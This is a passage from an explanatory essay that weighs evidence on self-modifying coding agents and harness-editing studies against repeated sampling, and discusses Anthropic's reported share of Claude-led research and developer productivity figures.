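These programs solve mathematical problems and don't modify the agent that writes them. In an experiment closer to self-modification, random sampling and the two code evolution systems designed harnesses for answering competition mathematics questions with GPT-4.1-nano. Random sampling could test 50 designs, and the other two methods tested similar numbers. On the following year's questions, the designs each method chose did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, which needs no search.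 When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising random designs before choosing one, they found a harness about as good as a vote among ten answers.

Darzi and colleagues found evidence for self-modification when each method had the same budget, up to 8,496 task evaluations on HumanEval+ or 9,280 on Polyglot. Their own method starts by testing 96 edits, and the best of these gives a rough baseline for a search that stops there. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot, the original agent solved 57.4 per cent of held-out tasks, the best early edit 60.6, the Huxley-Gödel selection rule 64.0 and their method 65.2. On HumanEval+ with the same model, their method scored only 1.5 points higher than the best early edit, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 4.7.

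The early-edit baseline uses only part of the budget, and the comparison doesn't include repeated attempts by the original agent. The evaluations used by one search would have been enough for about 85 attempts at each of the 100 held-out HumanEval+ tasks. For a team with tens of thousands of tasks, the same budget would allow less than one additional attempt per task, so the returned agent could still be the better choice.

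Spending less on evaluation also helps. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes SIFT, a system that uses a language model to compare pairs of edits and runs full tests only on the most promising ones. Fu and colleagues report that SIFT did better on Polyglot than earlier self-modification searches while using less computing, time and money. This shows that such searches can become more efficient, but not that they beat repeated sampling.

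### Which model to pay for

A team with a fixed budget also has to decide how much to spend on the model that writes the edits and how much on the one that solves the tasks. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately across seven models and three benchmarks. The researchers scored each task before using its results to change the harness, so the edits couldn't exploit answers from that task.

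The choice of editor made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, even wrote more useful edits than Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark. Task-solving models differed much more in how much they gained. On SWE-bench Verified:

| Task-solving model | Before edits | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
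| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points |

Each gain is the highest from three editors, so luck inflates it somewhat. Opus had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room, but on another benchmark it loaded the written instructions in only 25 per cent of its runs, against 96 per cent for Opus, and often failed to follow them when it did.

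Buying a better task-solving model may improve results more than editing a weaker model's harness. When Lin and colleagues paired the weakest of three agents with its best editor and the strongest with its worst, the strongest still led by at least 18.6 points on every benchmark. Whether the stronger model is also better value depends on the two models' prices.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, found that the choice of model to edit the instructions can matter a lot. They selected 103 tasks on which written instructions helped strong models much more than weak ones. Three weak models averaged 29.4 per cent with the original instructions, 27.1 with their own rewrites, and 38.7 with rewrites by the stronger model Kimi-K3. These editors had no records of failed runs, whereas those in Lin and colleagues' study did, which may explain part of the difference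 between the two studies' results.

In a second experiment, the models did see their failures and revised their own instructions over five rounds. Giving them a guide to revising instructions raised final scores by 2.0 to 5.1 points compared with the same process without it. Yang and colleagues wrote the guide after studying failures on these 103 tasks, so it may help less on other tasks.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

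For a whole organisation, the fair comparison is with what its staff would have achieved without AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, but the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 finds no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

Both can be true because the share of work Claude does differs from how much it speeds up research. Suppose Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took people as long as before. The work would then take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If supervising Claude used up a quarter of the time saved, the figure would be 1.24. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work without adding any delay.

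AI can also speed up work that people lead, so the 26 per cent doesn't limit its total effect. But if experiments have to wait for processors, producing more ideas for experiments may barely speed up progress. The system card's finding rules out a sustained doubling but not a smaller acceleration.

Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude leads. If they overrate Claude's independence, the true share of work it leads is lower. Even an accurate share wouldn't show how valuable the work is, since a minor experiment could count as much as a major one.

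### More code and a few more releases

Studies of software developers find a similar gap between activity and output. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported 2.09 times as many pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for review) per developer at one firm. A higher count can mean more finished work, but it can also mean smaller changes or more corrections.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Releases may have risen less than coding activity because writing code is only part of producing a release. If coding used to take 36 per cent of the time and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, the total time would fall to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77 of the original. The same team could then produce 1.3 times as many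 releases. Another possible explanation is that much of the additional code had little value.

The same limit can apply to the coding agent. Suppose it submits 50 fixes per week, 40 of them correct, and its reviewers can check 60. An edit raises its output to 100 fixes per week, 80 of them correct. If the reviewers check 60 of these at random, users get about 48 correct fixes, a gain of 8 instead of 40. The edit would be much more useful if the team could also speed up review.

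These studies can show that counts of code changes are a poor measure of finished software, but not whether a self-modifying agent gains anything by changing itself, because they concern people who use AI tools and decide for themselves what to build and release. Anthropic's case is somewhat closer, since Claude contributes to research that may improve its successors, but people supervise that work. An agent that rewrites itself could remove some of the bottlenecks that limit human teams, or add to them by producing more changes for people to check.
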